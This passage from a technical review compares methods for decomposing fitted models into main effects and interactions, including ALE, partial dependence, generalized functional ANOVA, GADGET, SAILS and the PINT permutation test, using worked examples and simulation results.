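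Their counterexample for ALE is $f=x_1x_2$ in both populations. In the first, $x_1$ has mean 1 and $x_2$ has mean 0. In the second, $x_1$ has mean 0 and $x_2$ has a mean other than zero, for which we can take 2. With independent features the components are:

| Component | First population | Second population | Difference, averaged over the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $0$ | $0$ | 0 |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | $0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
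| Main effect of $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $0$ | 0 |
| Interaction | $x_1x_2-x_2$ | $x_1x_2-2x_1$ | −2 |

An analyst would conclude that the effect of $x_1$ on the outcome had changed, when only the distribution of the features had changed. Quintero and colleagues' formula for ALE averages over the marginal distribution of the other feature instead of the conditional one, but this makes no difference when the features are independent. PD-based proper fails too, because by P6 it gives the same components as ALE here. It is an additive decomposition, although Quintero and colleagues set partial dependence aside because they think it doesn't offer one.

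The two errors in the last column cancel. They always do when the models are the same, because both sets of components add up to the same function. The overall division between changed features and a changed relationship is therefore correct, and only the breakdown by component is wrong.

Quintero and colleagues propose that components should not depend on the distribution of the features. They prove that this is enough to avoid the error. They also prove that it is necessary for features with countably many possible values, under smoothness conditions, and conjecture that it is necessary for continuous features too.

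This condition conflicts with P1. For $f=x_1+x_2$, every method that meets P1 to P3 gives the main effect $x_1-\mathbb{E}[X_1]$. If the mean of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2, the constant rises by 2 and the main effect falls by 2, so every ID violates the condition. Quintero and colleagues use this function as their example against functional ANOVA. Leaving out the centering would fix this example, but not the one with $x_1x_2$, where the slope for $x_1$ changes from 0 to 2. In that example, the condition conflicts with P6, which requires averages over the actual distribution when features are independent.

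P2 to P5 are compatible with the condition. If we fix features at the same reference point in both populations and do not center the components, the same function has the same components in both. Quintero and colleagues mention another solution, an early form of functional ANOVA that averages over a uniform distribution. Both solutions evaluate the model at combinations of features that may never occur. Quintero and colleagues acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it.

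A less drastic solution is to decompose both models over one common distribution, such as the pooled data. Equal models then have equal components, and the method can still be an ID for the pooled data. Each model must make predictions for the other population's cases, but the comparison already requires some of this, since it averages the second model over the first population. The counterexample is therefore a good reason to avoid comparing components computed from different distributions, but not to avoid ALE when studying one population.

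### Should main effects explain as much as possible?

Many people look only at the main effects, so arguably these should reproduce the model as closely as possible. Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid propose a condition for this called stacked orthogonality. Generalized functional ANOVA makes an interaction uncorrelated with functions of its own features, whereas stacked orthogonality makes the interactions uncorrelated with the main effects of all features. The main effects then add up to the best additive approximation of $f$.

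The variance of $f$ also splits into one part for all the main effects together and one for all the interactions together, with no covariance between them. An analyst can therefore report how much an additive summary leaves out as a single number. Additive recovery still holds, because the best additive approximation of an additive function is the function itself.

With two features, generalized functional ANOVA already achieves all this. With three or more dependent features, the best additive approximation may use a feature that $f$ does not depend on. For $f=x_1x_2$ and three standard normal features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, generalized functional ANOVA gives main effects of $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2-1)$, which reproduce 64.0 percent of the variance. The best additive approximation lowers both coefficients to about 0.39 and adds $0.06(x_3^2-1)$. It reproduces 64.4 percent,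 so violating P2 improves the fit by less than half a percentage point.

The gain can be much larger. In the earlier example where $x_3$ usually equals $x_1x_2$, the best additive approximation, $0.8x_3$, explains 64 percent of the variance, while generalized functional ANOVA gives no main effects. But $f$ does not contain $x_3$, so if $0.8x_3$ is a main effect, some interaction involving $x_3$ must contain $-0.8x_3$ to cancel it. The decomposition then has both a main effect and an interaction for a feature the model never uses.

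Maximum explanation therefore conflicts with P2 when features are dependent, and no ID can guarantee it. Someone who needs a simple substitute for the model may accept a violation of P2, since $x_3$ does predict the model's output. An auditor checking whether the model uses a protected attribute such as sex should not, because the attribute could get a main effect merely by being correlated with an interaction of other features.

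### Are clean components enough to find interactions?

In principle, the full set of components from any ID is enough to tell whether two features interact. If they interact in $f$, at least one component containing both is non-zero, because otherwise $f$ would be a sum of functions that each leave out one of them. If they do not interact, every component containing both is zero by P2. In practice, few people compute more than the main effects and some pairs, and a pair component can be zero even though the two features interact, as in the $x_1x_2x_3$ example.

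The local effects of a feature contain this information before ALE averages them. Zhu and Apley use them to measure the feature's total effect, including its interactions of every order. Within each bin of $x_j$, they keep the changes in prediction separate and sort them by size. They join the smallest change from each bin into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on. They then shift the curves so that they are all zero at the same value of $x_j$, chosen to make the variance small. The total effect is the variance across all curves and all values of $x_j$.

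If $x_j$ has no interactions, the changes within a bin are identical and all the curves coincide. Zhu and Apley prove that the total effect is never smaller than the variance of the ALE main effect, and that the two are equal only when the feature has no interactions. For $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, we can calculate both:

$$\text{main effect: }\ \frac{\rho^2}{2},\qquad \text{total effect: }\ 1-\frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

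With independent features these are 0 and 1, so comparing them reveals an interaction that a flat main effect alone would not show. At $\rho=0.8$ they are 0.32 and 0.68. In this example the total effect equals the variance of $f_1+f_{12}$, but you can calculate it without computing $f_{12}$. It takes two predictions per case, the same as the main effect, no matter how many features interact.

For jagged models, sorting by size collects the accidentally small changes in one curve and the accidentally large ones in another, which makes the curves differ more than they should. Zhu and Apley's second version instead joins changes from cases with similar values of the other features. To find such cases, it repeatedly splits the cases in all bins on the same feature, choosing the feature that best separates large changes from small ones.

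They tested both versions on 10,000 simulated cases. In the true function, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $x_3$ has only a main effect, and $x_4$ plays no part. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 0.9. The table gives square roots, so the numbers are in the units of the prediction:

| Model and feature | Main effect | Total, sorted by size | Total, similar cases joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, $x_1$ | 1.156 | 1.627 | 1.633 |
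| Neural network, $x_3$ | 1.139 | 1.140 | 1.140 |
| Random forest, $x_1$ | 1.208 | 2.171 | 1.685 |
| Random forest, $x_3$ | 1.218 | 1.773 | 1.237 |
| Random forest, $x_4$ | 0.009 | 0.213 | 0.041 |

For the forest, sorting by size makes $x_3$ falsely appear to have strong interactions, and joining similar cases removes most of the error. A measure based on Shapley values ranked $x_3$ below $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the neural network but above both for the forest, although the two models predicted equally well in cross-validation. Zhu and Apley attribute this difference to the forest's poor extrapolation.

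In the bicycle data, with the logarithm of hourly rentals as the outcome, the working-day indicator has a main effect of 0.090 but a total effect of 0.561, the second largest of ten features. The total effect does not show which features the indicator interacts with, so Zhu and Apley compared the ALE interactions of all pairs containing it. The strongest was with the hour of the day, as the two rush-hour peaks are larger on working days and disappear on other days.

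*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, an algorithm that looks for regions of the data in which the interactions disappear. GADGET measures how much a feature's local effects vary among cases with similar values of that feature. Like a decision tree, it then finds the split that reduces this variation most and repeats the search within each part. Each final region gets its own main effects.

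GADGET works with ALE, partial dependence or Shapley values, provided that each case's local effect contains only components involving the feature of interest. ALE's local effects meet this condition because differencing removes all other components. For partial dependence, each case's curve has to be centered first.

The function in their main test is the sum of $x_3$ and a term linear in $x_1$, with slope 3 when $x_3$ is positive and $-3$ otherwise, so the correct split is at $x_3=0$. At each of four correlations between $x_1$ and $x_3$, they drew 30 samples of 1,000 cases and fitted a neural network to each. Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three versions of GADGET always chose $x_3$ for the first split. At 0.9, the ALE version did so in all 30 runs, compared with 97 percent for the Shapley version and 70 percent for the partial dependence version. With a correctly specified additive model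 that included the interaction, the partial dependence version chose $x_3$ in 97 percent of runs, so most of its failures came from how the network extrapolated.

ALE did less well in a second test, with five independent features and an effect of $x_1$ whose slope differs across five regions. With boosted trees, the ALE version found a median of seven regions, while partial dependence found the correct five. With a random forest, ALE found nine and partial dependence again found five. ALE's advantage therefore depends on correlation between features, and jagged models can cause it to split too often.

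Regions describe the shape of an interaction well when it switches on and off. For a smooth interaction such as $x_1x_2$, any finite number of regions leaves some variation. *SAILS*, which fits a smooth curve for each other feature within every bin of $x_j$, handles this case better. Heiß and colleagues use the curves to detect and classify interactions. If the curve for $x_l$ is the same in every bin, the interaction is linear in $x_j$. If only the curve's scale changes between bins, the interaction is a product of one function of $x_j$ and one of $x_l$.

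They tested this on 30 samples of 1,000 cases each, using a known function of nine features in which $x_1$ interacts with five others and three features have no effect. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, *SAILS* classified every interaction correctly and rarely flagged an irrelevant feature. Detection remained reliable when they correlated $x_1$ with an irrelevant feature at about 0.85. The check for products failed for a feature with a similarly strong correlation, because no value of that feature occurred in every bin. Adding three-way interactions made that check unreliable even for features outside those interactions.

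If a model has only pair interactions, the curves do not depend on the choice of ID, because pair components from two IDs differ only by functions of one feature. Taking the slope in $x_j$ removes any function of $x_l$, and a function of $x_j$ alone is constant within a narrow bin. Heiß and colleagues conjecture a similar link between their curves and generalized functional ANOVA but do not prove that the fitted curves recover it.

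*SAILS* can break P2 when the model has higher-order interactions. Suppose the example in which $x_3$ usually equals $x_1x_2$ also has a feature $x_4$, independent of the others, and let $f=x_4x_1x_2$. The local effect of $x_4$ is $x_1x_2$, and the sum of curves that fits it best is $0.8x_3$. The *SAILS* decomposition would therefore include an interaction between $x_4$ and $x_3$, even though $f$ does not use $x_3$. The poor fit would serve as a warning. The curves would explain only 64 percent of the variation in the local effects, a figure Heiß and colleagues recommend checking. It averaged 96 percent in their application to electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. The model there predicted extra demand when low sunlight coincided with daytime hours or cold weather, plausibly because of lighting and heating.

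**Separating real interactions from spurious ones.** P1 to P6 concern the fitted function, so a method can meet all of them and still display an interaction that the model learned by mistake. Herbinger and colleagues address this with a procedure called PINT, which repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, refits the model and measures how much the local effects vary when there is nothing to learn. It keeps only the features whose local effects vary more in the original model than in nearly all the refitted ones.

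In a test of PINT, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_2$ with only a main effect, and $x_4$ is irrelevant. Without PINT, GADGET also split on $x_3$, and sometimes on $x_4$. With 100 shuffles per sample, PINT always excluded $x_3$ and $x_4$, and it kept $x_1$ and $x_2$ except in a few runs with ALE. PINT's error rate is guaranteed only if the learning algorithm is no more likely to learn a false interaction from the real data than from the shuffled data. This condition can fail when features are strongly dependent and the false interaction is easier to learn than the true one.
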